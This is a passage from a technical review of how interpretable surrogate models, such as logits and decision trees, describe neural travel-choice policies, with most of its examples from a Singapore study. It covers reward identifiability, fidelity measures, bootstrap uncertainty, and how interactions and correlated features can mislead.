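Only $V$ is unknown, and the analyst can find it by solving the linear equations, one for each state. The remaining rewards then follow from $r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the analyst knows the average reward across actions in each state, weighted by some fixed reference policy.

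An anchor is credible when the payoff of some action is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read serial fiction online. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting to zero. The Singapore model has no such action. Travel is the only action available in every state, and setting its reward to zero everywhere would assume that people neither like nor dislike travelling. A bad anchor could not be detected from the data, because the estimated rewards would still reproduce the policy perfectly.

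Observing the same people in a second environment can replace the anchor. The shaping function $c$ leaves the policy unchanged only for the transition probabilities used to construct $r_c$, so most of the candidate rewards will predict the wrong behaviour in an environment where the same actions lead to different states. Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

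In one of Fu's experiments, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by a purely imitative method failed completely, but the robot learned a new crawling gait using the reward recovered by Fu's adversarial method. This method has its own guarantee, which requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The Singapore model has deterministic transitions, but its $g$ depends on the action, so the guarantee does not cover it.

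Most of these methods also assume that people correctly predict the results of their actions. If commuters wrongly believe that the 7:30 train is always late, the estimated reward will include a dislike of leaving at 7:30.

### Closures, delays and fares

Rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the person's destination in the first example closes, so that setting out only leads back home. With the original reward, the log-odds of leaving fall from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. With the shaped reward, setting out is still worth 2, so the probability stays at 0.88. A surrogate with fixed coefficients also predicts 0.88, because none of its features has changed.

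Van der Laan and colleagues show that every equivalent reward gives the same prediction when an action is removed and the remaining actions lead where they did before. Even the trivial reward $\ln\pi$ works, provided the analyst recalculates the best policy for the whole sequence. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) do in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, that adversarial methods cannot support counterfactual analysis at all, since they identify rewards only up to equivalence.

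For example, suppose a person has one chance to go out this evening and takes it with probability 0.3. Once on the way, they go to an "other" activity with probability 0.9 and turn back with probability 0.1. With $\ln\pi$ as the reward, the value of being on the way is $\ln(0.9+0.1)=0$. If every "other" activity closes, that value falls to $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30. The odds of leaving home are then a tenth of what they were, and the probability drops from 0.30 to 0.04. If an analyst only masked "other" in the surrogate, the simulation would wrongly show 30 percent of people still leaving home and all of them turning back.

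A similar argument covers fares. Subtracting a known amount of reward from an action changes all the equivalent rewards in the same way, so they all predict the same response. Applying this to a real fare would require a price coefficient, which the Singapore model lacks. Subtracting the fare from the surrogate's score for travel would also be a mistake, because it would predict fewer departures now for both a flat fare and a surcharge that ends at 8 a.m. Someone who has to get to work today pays a flat fare whether they leave now or in 15 minutes, so the fare lowers both action values by about the same amount and hardly affects the log-odds of leaving now. The surcharge lowers only the value of leaving before 8 a.m.

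Delays are even harder for this model to handle. Its state includes neither a destination nor a distance, and a trip ends when the policy selects an activity, so the model has no journey time to lengthen if the trains slow down. Tran and colleagues add that a large closure or toll changes congestion, so a forecast also needs a model of how travellers affect one another.

### Networks whose scores are not action values

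A softmax layer does not turn a network's scores into action values. The behaviour-cloning network in the Singapore study also ends in a softmax, but it was trained without a reward. One can always treat its scores as the action values of the trivial reward, but this gives no information beyond the probabilities.

Log-odds can also fail to reflect differences in value when a network does maximise a reward. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy normally takes the best action every time, so the log-odds grow as training continues and their final size depends partly on when training stopped. The common ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest value most of the time and otherwise picks a different one at random. If there are two actions and the rule takes the better one 90 percent of the time, the log-odds are 2.20 whether the values differ by 0.01 or by 100. The noise scale may also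 vary between states, in which case log-odds twice as large could reflect twice the difference in value or half the noise.

The premise is more plausible for the Singapore policy network. Its training reward included the term $-\ln\pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, so a fully trained network should be a softmax of its action values. PPO does not provide those values. An analyst could still test this by simulating many days from the same state, starting some with one action and the rest with another, and comparing the difference in average total training reward with the log-odds of the two actions.

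### What the coefficients are good for

Many uses of a surrogate require no claim about preferences. The coefficients can show how the network's probability of leaving home varies with the hour and with employment, and where the network treats two groups differently or behaves oddly. The surrogate can also simulate ordinary days under present conditions. Economists call such a model *reduced-form*, because it summarises behaviour without explaining it by preferences and beliefs. Kang and colleagues show that imitating behaviour is a strictly easier problem than recovering a reward.

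A reduced-form model can predict responses to a policy that has varied in the past. If the Singapore survey had covered periods with different fares, the surrogate could have included a fare coefficient and forecast the effect of similar changes. Past data are less helpful for predicting responses to a policy that has not been tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a large cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and co-workers therefore estimated car owners' preferences and simulated the market under other taxes. Such forecasts depend on strong assumptions, but some have proved accurate when tested. In 2006, Todd and Wolpin fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group changed its behaviour.

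Two reviews from August 2026 describe the Singapore surrogate differently. Rawat and Rust write that it recovers "interpretable preference parameters". Tran and colleagues conclude that a faithful surrogate describes the learned policy, but not necessarily true utility. They leave open whether the study identifies preferences and whether its results would hold after an intervention. The equations in Rawat and Rust's review support the more cautious conclusion, because the log-odds in them are differences in action value. Liang and colleagues mostly make the same distinction, using "behavioral patterns" for what the surrogate shows and "preferences" for the output of the reward network.

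## How can one tell whether the surrogate matches the network?

Every use of the coefficients described so far assumes that the surrogate behaves like the network. For Singapore this remains an assumption, because Liang and colleagues score the surrogate against real days in their preprint and report no measure of its fidelity to the policy network. The surrogate's accuracy cannot show whether it matches the network, because two models can be equally accurate but correct about different people. A direct comparison of the two models can, but its result depends heavily on the measure.

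### Agreement on the most likely action

The simplest measure is the share of states in which both models give their highest probability to the same action. For $n$ states, with teacher probabilities $p_{ia}$ and surrogate probabilities $q_{ia}$, it is

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_a q_{ia}=\arg\max_a p_{ia}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as one if the two actions are the same and zero if they differ.

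The rate of agreement between the surrogate and the network is almost useless for a travel policy. People in the Singapore survey made 50,807 trips, or about 2.3 each, so about 5 percent of the day's steps involve a change of activity. A rule that always predicts "no change" would match the recorded action in about 95 percent of steps. It might match the network's most likely action even more often, since staying is still the most likely action when the network gives leaving home a probability of 0.3. A surrogate could reach 95 percent agreement with coefficients of zero for the hour, age and employment.

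Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report an extreme case of this in *ReShap*. They trained policies for the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner with three standard methods (PPO, DQN and A2C) and fitted simple surrogates to each. The A2C policy for MsPacman took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a surrogate that always chose that action agreed with it perfectly. They rightly treat the A2C results for both games as uninformative.

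Agreement can also be too strict a measure. Dispoto and colleagues tested their method on a pole-balancing task with 100 numbered actions, in which the force on the cart was three times the sine of a value between 0 and $4\pi$. The sine repeats, so several actions push the cart with nearly the same force. A surrogate that always chose a different action from the network's, but one with the same force, would balance the pole just as well and have zero agreement.

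A further problem arises when the analyst has only a record of the actions the teacher took, each drawn at random from its probabilities. By the same arithmetic as for the simulated days, even a perfect copy of a teacher that leaves with probability 0.3 will match the record only 58 percent of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which describes a small model that imitates a language-model agent, handles this by comparing the student with a second draw from the teacher. Its score uses balanced accuracy, which averages the match rate over the actions so that a rare action counts as much as a common one. For two actions, the expected balanced accuracy of a second draw is

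$$S=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \frac{p_a^2}{\pi_a}\Big]$$

where $\pi_a$ is the overall share of action $a$. The student's fidelity is its own balanced accuracy divided by $S$. A student that always picks the likelier action can score above 1, so a high ratio doesn't prove that it is a good copy. Anyone who can query the teacher avoids the problem by comparing probabilities directly.

### Comparing probabilities

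The cross-entropy fit minimises the mean KL divergence, so the natural measure is the mean of the same divergence, $D(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$, over held-out states. It can change a lot with differences that hardly matter. In the earlier example, the network gave leaving a probability of 0.1, the surrogate gave it one in a thousand, and the divergence was 0.37. If the surrogate gave it one in a million, the divergence would be 1.06, although the surrogate almost never leaves in either case. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares a trained network with a formula meant to explain it and reports the same behaviour. In the hardest comparisons, the KL divergence became large while the two still chose the same output most of the time.

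Two bounded measures change less between these two cases. The *total variation*, $\tfrac12\sum_a|p_a-q_a|$, is 0.10 in both. The *squared Hellinger distance*, $\tfrac12\sum_a(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a})^2$, rises from 0.042 to 0.051. *ExplainReduce* uses this distance as a more numerically stable replacement for the KL divergence.

*R-squared* is more familiar to most readers. On probabilities it is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_a(p_{ia}-q_{ia})^2}{\sum_i\sum_a(p_{ia}-\bar p_a)^2}$$

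where $\bar p_a$ is the teacher's average probability for action $a$. An analyst can also calculate it on the log-odds, the quantity that the coefficients add up to. The two versions weight errors very differently, as the two fitting methods did. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on faster language models, gives the earlier two-action approximation in a form that covers any number of actions. If $e_a$ is a small error in the score of action $a$, the KL divergence is about

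$$\frac12\Big[\sum_a p_a e_a^2-\Big(\sum_a p_a e_a\Big)^2\Big]$$

which is half the variance of the errors, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. R-squared on the log-odds has no such weights, so it counts errors on very unlikely actions in full.

### Why a baseline is needed

A mean KL divergence of 0.01 per quarter-hour could be good or bad. It depends on how much the network's probabilities vary in the first place, which suggests dividing by the divergence of some simple reference model $r$:

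$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,q_i)}{\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,r_i)}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that only equals the reference, and negative for a worse one. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score of this form based on squared differences, and stresses that the analyst has to name the reference. The usual reference is a constant, the teacher's average probabilities over all states, but this is too weak for a travel policy.

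Suppose a resident spends half of the quarter-hours at home and half at work, ignoring travel time. At each place, one quarter-hour in ten falls in rush hour. The network's probability of leaving is 0.3 in those quarter-hours and 0.01 in the rest, which averages 0.039. Two different surrogates match this average. Surrogate A, whose only feature is the current activity, gives 0.039 throughout. Surrogate B, whose rush-hour coefficient is too small, gives 0.165 in rush hour and 0.025 otherwise.

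| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-action agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| R-squared on probabilities | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| R-squared on the log-odds of leaving | −0.82 | 0.33 |
| Share of KL explained, constant reference | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Share of KL explained, average for the current activity as reference | 0 | 0.79 |

Surrogate A leaves out rush hour, yet it explains 93 percent of the divergence from a constant, mostly because people at home are usually still at home 15 minutes later. The last row removes this effect by using the average probabilities for each current activity as the reference. This would be the most useful number to publish for the Singapore surrogate, because it would measure how much the coefficients for hour, duration and personal characteristics contribute together.

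The R-squared is negative because it is measured on log-odds. Surrogate A overestimates the chance of leaving in an ordinary quarter-hour by a factor of four, which is a large error in log-odds but a small one in probability. A cross-entropy fit matches average probabilities but not necessarily average log-odds, so predicting a constant can give a smaller squared error in log-odds than the surrogate does.

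Economists often report McFadden's pseudo-R-squared, which compares the log-likelihood of a logit model with that of a model with only constants. It would be misleading with soft labels, because the cross-entropy includes the entropy of the network's choice probabilities, so even a perfect copy of the network would score only 0.87 in this example. The KL divergence subtracts this entropy, so using it instead restores a maximum of 1.

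### The Ann Arbor trees

Zhao and colleagues measured both fidelity and accuracy in their 2019 study of commuters in Ann Arbor, so it shows how far the two can differ. In the study, 1,163 University of Michigan students and staff each considered seven scenarios in which an on-demand service replaced the bus system, and said whether they would use the new service. The teacher model combined 500 boosted decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The student models were single trees with at most ten end points, trained on the teacher's probabilities of switching.

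| People covered by the tree | R-squared with the teacher | Student's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on real choices | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.866 |
| Lowest of six income levels | 0.36 | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.871 |
| Third income level | 0.51 | 0.749 | 0.674 | 0.859 |
| Fifth income level | 0.80 | 0.882 | 0.723 | 0.897 |

The student tree for the whole population left 70 percent of the variance in the teacher's probabilities unexplained. It still predicted real choices slightly better than a tree trained on those choices, a difference Zhao and colleagues found statistically significant. Part of the gain came from extra data, because the student had learned from 86 percent of the observations, compared with 60 percent for the other tree. When they trained another comparison tree on the same 86 percent, its accuracy was 0.723, which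 leaves a gain of about one percentage point.

The surrogate's accuracy also rose in Singapore when it was trained on soft labels, but the Ann Arbor result shows that a surrogate can gain accuracy this way and still describe the teacher poorly. The Ann Arbor accuracies also have a high baseline. A model that always predicted a refusal to switch would score about 0.65, because 65 percent of the responses were refusals.

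Fitting a separate tree to each income level improved the R-squared at every level, most of all at the fifth. This in effect let income interact with every other variable. But part of the improvement comes from the model's larger size, since six trees can have sixty end points. Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting at the third income level, where the R-squared is much higher than at the lowest level but the student's accuracy is no better. They also know of no threshold above which a student's explanation should be trusted.

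Dividing people by how they currently travel raised the R-squared to 0.49 for cyclists but lowered it to 0.24 for drivers, possibly because drivers differ too much from one another for one small tree to describe. An overall score of 0.30 would not have shown this difference between the groups.

### Where the errors are

An average over all states gives most weight to the most common ones. If the analyst divides the states into groups, the total divergence is the sum of each group's average divergence multiplied by its share of the states. In the rush-hour example, the tenth of states that a transport planner cares about most accounts for 73 percent of surrogate A's divergence and 51 percent of surrogate B's.

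Burger tested logistic surrogates of a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Each surrogate described the network around one point where it was almost exactly undecided. Burger used the network's mean probability in each neighbourhood as the reference for scoring. The surrogates scored 0.74 on average over the whole neighbourhood, but only 0.26 in the inner region closest to the point being explained. That region held only 4.3 percent of the test cases, so the failure there barely affected the overall score. Training on the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference. The network's boundary was curved, and a logistic model can only represent a straight one.

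For a travel surrogate, an analyst could separately report the share of divergence explained for people at home between 6 and 8 a.m., people at work in the late afternoon, and people already travelling. A chart of average probabilities by hour would be less informative, because fitting the surrogate makes those averages match the network's.

### Letting the surrogate act

All these measures compare the models one state at a time. Another test is to let the surrogate choose the actions and see what happens. In reinforcement learning the usual score is the *return*, the expected sum of discounted rewards:

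$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Return measures how well the surrogate performs the task, so it reflects mistakes that build up over time but not harmless disagreements with the network. It doesn't measure whether the surrogate performs the task the same way the network does.

There is a guarantee that connects return with agreement. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves it for students that always take a definite action, compared with a teacher that always takes its most likely one. If the student disagrees in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them, it loses at most

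$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. Rewards of that size can never make two returns differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee is empty unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1-\gamma$. With the common discount factor of 0.99, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent.

The guarantee is weak because it treats every disagreement as the worst possible mistake. Garrido-Merchán obtained a tighter one by weighting each disagreement by how much the teacher's action would have gained over the student's. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, this was typically about 13,700 times tighter and gave a useful limit in all fifteen runs. The tighter guarantee requires exact knowledge of the environment. It also does not apply directly to a travel surrogate, which draws its actions at random. If a travel network always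 took its most likely action instead, the simulated traveller might never leave home.

Published results confirm that agreement predicts return poorly. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of each policy and trained three kinds of surrogate on the actions it took. They used the two Atari games and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's.

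| Task and teacher | Logistic regression | Linear regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | 74.1 | 64.3 | about 100 |
| MsPacman, DQN | 87.1 | 41.9 | about 100 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 107.0 | about 0 | 102.7 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 90.5 | about 0 | 98.9 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 99.1 | −258.1 | 81.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 198.4 | −1,471.0 | 45.6 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 44.9 | −598.8 | 55.0 |

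For the DQN policy in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0 percent of states and the logistic surrogate in 73.0 percent. Yet the tree earned less than half the teacher's return, while the logistic surrogate earned almost twice as much as the teacher. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar mismatches between agreement and performance. In MsPacman, a logistic surrogate of a PPO policy agreed with it in 82.9 percent of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its DQN teacher in only 54.7 percent of states but played better than the teacher.

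Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network, but if the goal is to explain it, a return of 198 percent is a warning that the surrogate may behave differently from the network, as is the high score of the distilled Q\*bert player.

The failure of linear regression is weak evidence about linear models in general. The linear regression surrogates predicted the action's number and rounded it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine. Logistic regression also uses weighted sums of the features, but it avoids this problem by giving each action its own score. LunarLander's features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, but in the Atari games the features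 were 16 unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so nobody could have interpreted the coefficients of even a faithful surrogate.

Linear surrogates have done well on other tasks. Dispoto and colleagues obtained linear policies for pole balancing that performed close to the original network, and the results improved when training took account of how much each action mattered. Kohler and colleagues compared linear policies, trees and small networks as students and found that they almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks. The students fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best training method for each. None could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables.

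Return is of little use for judging the Singapore surrogate, because the survey doesn't determine what reward its residents receive. An equivalent test is to simulate days with the network and with the surrogate, starting from the same people, and compare the number of trips, the departure times and the length of each activity. Small errors quickly become visible this way. Over five hours at home outside rush hour, 18 percent of people would leave under the example network, which has a leaving probability of 0.01 per quarter-hour. Under surrogate B, with a probability of 0.025, 40 percent would leave, even though it agrees with the network on the most likely action in every state.

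### How certain are the coefficients?

Liang and colleagues trained all 100 bootstrap surrogates on the same policy network. Their intervals therefore omit any variation that would come from retraining the network with different random starting weights or a different sample of residents.

In terms of variance, the uncertainty of a coefficient $\hat\beta$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta\mid\text{network})\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta\mid\text{network}]\big)$$

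The Singapore intervals estimate the variance inside the first term for one network. The second term could be small, since networks with different weights may give nearly the same probabilities, but checking this requires retraining the network.

Even the first term may be too small. If each observation in the bootstrap is a single quarter-hour, the method treats the 96 quarter-hours of one person's day as independent. But they share the same age, income and job, so the surrogate is likely to make similar errors in many of them. If these errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the true variance is $1+95\rho$ times the variance for independent quarter-hours. A correlation of 0.1 would make the correct interval 3.2 times as wide. Drawing only 80 percent of the observations each time does widen the interval, but only by 12 percent. Drawing whole people, each with their full day, would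 fix the problem.

A bootstrap that covers both terms would repeat the following steps.

1. Draw 17,549 people with replacement from the training set, with all of their quarter-hours.
2. Train a new policy network on them, from new random starting weights.
3. Query it in those people's states and fit a surrogate to its probabilities.
4. Record the identified quantities, such as the difference between the travel and home coefficients for women.

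The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the recorded values. To find out how much of its width comes from training alone, the analyst can train several networks on the original people, changing only the random starting weights and other random draws in training.

Adversarial training is much slower than fitting a logit, and 100 new networks may be too many to train. Ten would be enough to detect a serious problem, though not to measure it well. If the coefficients are normally distributed across networks, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate from ten.

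Whether the network needs to be retrained from different random weights depends on the claim. An audit of one particular network before a city uses it doesn't require retraining, because other networks are irrelevant. It needs only a fidelity score for that network, with an interval from resampling the held-out people. Retraining is necessary for a claim about how women in Singapore travel, because if the coefficient changes sign when the starting weights change, it reflects chance in the training rather than how women travel.

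In Ann Arbor, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole process 30 times, each time dividing the data at random and fitting a new teacher and new students. The standard deviation of the R-squared was 0.011 for the whole population and 0.038 for the fifth income level. This small spread shows that the students were about equally faithful every time, but not whether they contained the same rules. The trees that Zhao and colleagues interpret come from one repetition chosen at random. Kohler and colleagues repeated their distillations up to 50 times per method and task, but they took their teachers from a public collection of trained networks, so their results omit the variation between teachers.

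Retrained networks also provide a standard for judging fidelity. Suppose two networks trained on the same people differ by a mean KL divergence of 0.01. A surrogate with a divergence of 0.011 from its teacher would then be about as close to the teacher as a second training run is, and improving the match further would mostly mean fitting the peculiarities of one network. If the two networks differed by only 0.0001, the same surrogate would be missing something that both had learned.

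A stable fidelity score does not guarantee stable coefficients. In another experiment, Burger used local linear surrogates to explain a model's income predictions for 250 people in census data. Burger shuffled values within columns of the data used to fit the surrogates, which preserved each feature's values but broke the links between features. The most important feature changed in 16 to 20 percent of the explanations, depending on which columns Burger shuffled, while the surrogates' average error on real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Even drawing a second sample in the same way changed the most important feature in 8 percent of cases.

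## In what ways can the surrogate mislead about the network?

A coefficient summarises the network's response to one feature over all the sampled states. If that response differs from state to state, or if two features always change together, surrogates fitted to the same network can have very different coefficients, and their fidelity scores may still be good.

### Interactions

Suppose a network gives day workers a probability of 0.9 of leaving home at 7 a.m. and 0.1 at 7 p.m., and night workers the reverse. Let $x_1$ be 1 for evening and 0 for morning, and let $x_2$ be 1 for night workers and 0 for day workers. The probability is then 0.9 when $x_1=x_2$ and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common.

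Changing either the time of day or the type of worker changes the network's probability by 0.8, but the best additive logit, which has one coefficient per feature and none for combinations, sets both coefficients to zero. The network's average probability is 0.5 in the morning, in the evening, for day workers and for night workers. The first-order condition requires the surrogate to match these averages, which it does by giving 0.5 in every state.

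The coefficient of evening also depends on how many night workers are in the sample:

| Night workers in the sample | Coefficient of evening |
|---|---|
| None | −4.39 |
| 25% | −1.69 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.69 |
| All | 4.39 |

All five surrogates are correct fits to the same network. You could detect the problem with the zero-coefficient surrogate from its fidelity score, since its mean KL divergence of 0.37 is no better than that of a constant prediction. But a surrogate fitted and tested only on day workers has perfect fidelity, even though its coefficient has the wrong sign for everyone who works at night.

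The usual remedy is an *interaction term*, the product of the two features with its own coefficient. Here it makes the fit exact:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{leave})}{P(\text{stay})}=2.20-4.39\,x_1-4.39\,x_2+8.79\,x_1x_2$$

The coefficient of evening now describes day workers only. For night workers, one has to add the interaction, which turns −4.39 into about 4.39.

In the Singapore surrogate, full-time workers' odds of leaving home are 1.72 times those of part-time workers at every hour of the day. If the network's ratio were 3 in the morning and below 1 in the evening, the table would still show only one number. Interaction terms would let the ratio vary by hour, but it is hard to choose which ones to add. Thirty-two features make 496 pairs, and even after excluding pairs that can never occur together, such as two different time slots, there are too many for a readable table. A sensible place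 to start is with groups of states where the surrogate's fidelity is low.

An analyst can also fit a separate surrogate to each group, which lets the grouping feature interact with all the others. Separate fits for day and night workers would reproduce this network exactly, but separate fits for men and women would leave the coefficient of evening at zero in both groups. In Ann Arbor, Zhao and colleagues fit separate trees by income level, and the trees used different features. The three trees they printed all used travel times and the current way of commuting. The tree for the lowest income level also used waiting time, the third level's used gender, and the fifth level's used car ownership and the number of extra passengers. Some of these differences may be accidental, since a tree's splits can change when the data change slightly.

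Trees find interactions without the analyst having to specify them. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that trees can represent a steady trend only as a series of steps, whereas a logit can represent it with one coefficient.

### Dividing the state space automatically

If the analyst doesn't know which groups to use, an algorithm can look for them. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a simple model in each. The policies in the paper control physical systems through continuous actions such as forces, so the simple models are linear functions instead of logits.

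The algorithm starts with one linear function for all states. It then selects states that are far from the centre of their region and where the original policy's *critic*, a network that estimates action values, gives the surrogate's action a low value. It groups these states into clusters, makes each cluster's centre the centre of a new region, and refits. Every state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, which makes the regions a Voronoi diagram. A low value can also mean that the state is bad whatever the policy does, so the algorithm may add some regions where the surrogate was already adequate.

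Deproost and colleagues ran the method 20 times on each of four tasks.

| Task | Network's return | Surrogate's return | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (reach a corner, avoid a pit) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

Placing the new centres at random gave similar returns on the first three tasks but needed roughly two to three times as many functions. On BipedalWalker, its return was worse, at 195.1, with 364 functions.

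One MountainCar run needed only three easy-to-follow functions. In the middle of the valley, the force is −1.85 times the position plus 39.9 times the velocity, minus 1.57. On the left slope, the coefficient of position is −8.97. On the right slope, the force is constant because the car only has to keep accelerating. A single linear function would have had to blend these three responses to position.

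The BipedalWalker surrogate is much harder to read. Its 117 linear functions of 24 state variables contain about 2,900 numbers for each component of the action, and it still loses more than a quarter of the return. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

Defining "nearest" is a further problem for a travel policy, because the analyst would have to decide how many hours' difference in time of day counts as much as the difference between having a job and being retired. The method also needs action values to decide when to add a region, although it could use the KL divergence between the network and the surrogate instead. Named groups, such as night workers, seem preferable when they capture most of the difference.

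### Curvature

A linear surrogate can also miss the effect of a single feature if that effect changes direction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on data following $x\sin x$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network fitted the function with an R-squared of 0.98, but a linear surrogate of the network had an R-squared of −0.01. The function is symmetric around zero, so every rise on one side cancels a fall on the other, and the best straight line is flat. Someone who saw only the surrogate's coefficient would conclude that $x$ had no effect, even though it was the network's only input.

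A logit with a linear duration term can miss an effect that changes direction. Suppose the network's probability of leaving an "other" activity is 0.3 soon after arrival, when quick errands end, 0.05 after two hours and 0.3 after four. If the three durations are equally common, the duration coefficient is zero and the surrogate predicts 0.217 at all three. The coefficient would be negative in a sample of visits of up to two hours and positive in a sample of longer ones.

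The Singapore surrogate is vulnerable to this problem because it has only one duration coefficient per action. If the network's probability of continuing an activity first rises and then falls with duration, as the estimated reward does, the surrogate cannot show it. The surrogate handles time of day better, with a separate coefficient for each of the twelve slots, and it would also work to divide duration into bands with a coefficient for each. Narrower bands follow a curve more closely but require more coefficients, with fewer states to estimate each one. A squared term needs fewer coefficients than bands but can represent only one change of direction.

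### Correlated features

Interactions and curvature usually reduce fidelity, at least on a varied sample, but correlated features may not. In a one-day diary that starts at midnight, anyone who has not yet gone out has been at home for as many hours as have passed since midnight. Suppose the network's log-odds of leaving rise by 0.5 with each hour of the day and do not depend on the time spent at home. The three surrogates below match the network exactly for everyone who has been at home since midnight, but they give different predictions for a night worker who came home at 6 a.m.

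| Coefficient per hour on the clock | Coefficient per hour at home | Leaves at 7, home since midnight | Leaves at 7, home since 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Only the first set of coefficients describes the network. If nobody in the sample has come home during the diary day, the labels cannot determine which set the program returns. A penalty on squared coefficients would give each feature a coefficient of 0.25, so half of the effect would be assigned to a feature the network ignores.

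Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can agree with a black box in every case that can occur and still use different features. In their example, two features are always equal. The black box outputs yes when the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation outputs yes when the first one is. If the second feature is race and the first is something innocuous, the explanation hides a dependence on race that people would object to.

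A surrogate can also show a dependence that the network doesn't have. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a similar problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. This model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

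When the network's response to a feature is curved, a surrogate with only a straight-line term for that feature can attribute some or all of the effect to a correlated one. Suppose a network uses only age, and the probability it assigns to leaving home in some hour is 0.5 at ages 30 and 50 but 0.12 at 70. Everyone aged 70 in the sample is retired and nobody else is. A logit with a straight-line term for age and a dummy for retirement fits perfectly, with a coefficient of zero for age and −2 for retirement, so it attributes the whole effect of age to retirement, which the network does not use.

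Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed each of 41 law students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations. The explanations agreed with the model in 97 to 99 percent of cases. About one student in ten trusted the model after seeing its actual rules or an explanation that mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender and featured past jail terms and missed court dates instead, 88 percent trusted the model. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The percentages are rough because each group had about ten students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

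Newer work also finds that models can give similar outputs for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification tasks, to see when an open model can stand in for a closed one. Even when two models made similar predictions, the parts of the input that caused those predictions could differ sharply. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes a similar problem in engineering, where equally accurate fast approximations of a slow simulation can lead to conflicting conclusions about which features matter.

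A high *variance inflation factor* is a standard warning sign. A feature's factor is 1 divided by the share of its variance that the other features leave unexplained. If they predict it with an R-squared of 0.8, the factor is 5, which is a common upper limit. All the features in the Ann Arbor study were within that limit. In the diary example, the factor is infinite for people who have been at home since midnight. When two features are this hard to separate, it is safer to report their joint effect, which is 0.5 per hour in all three surrogates.

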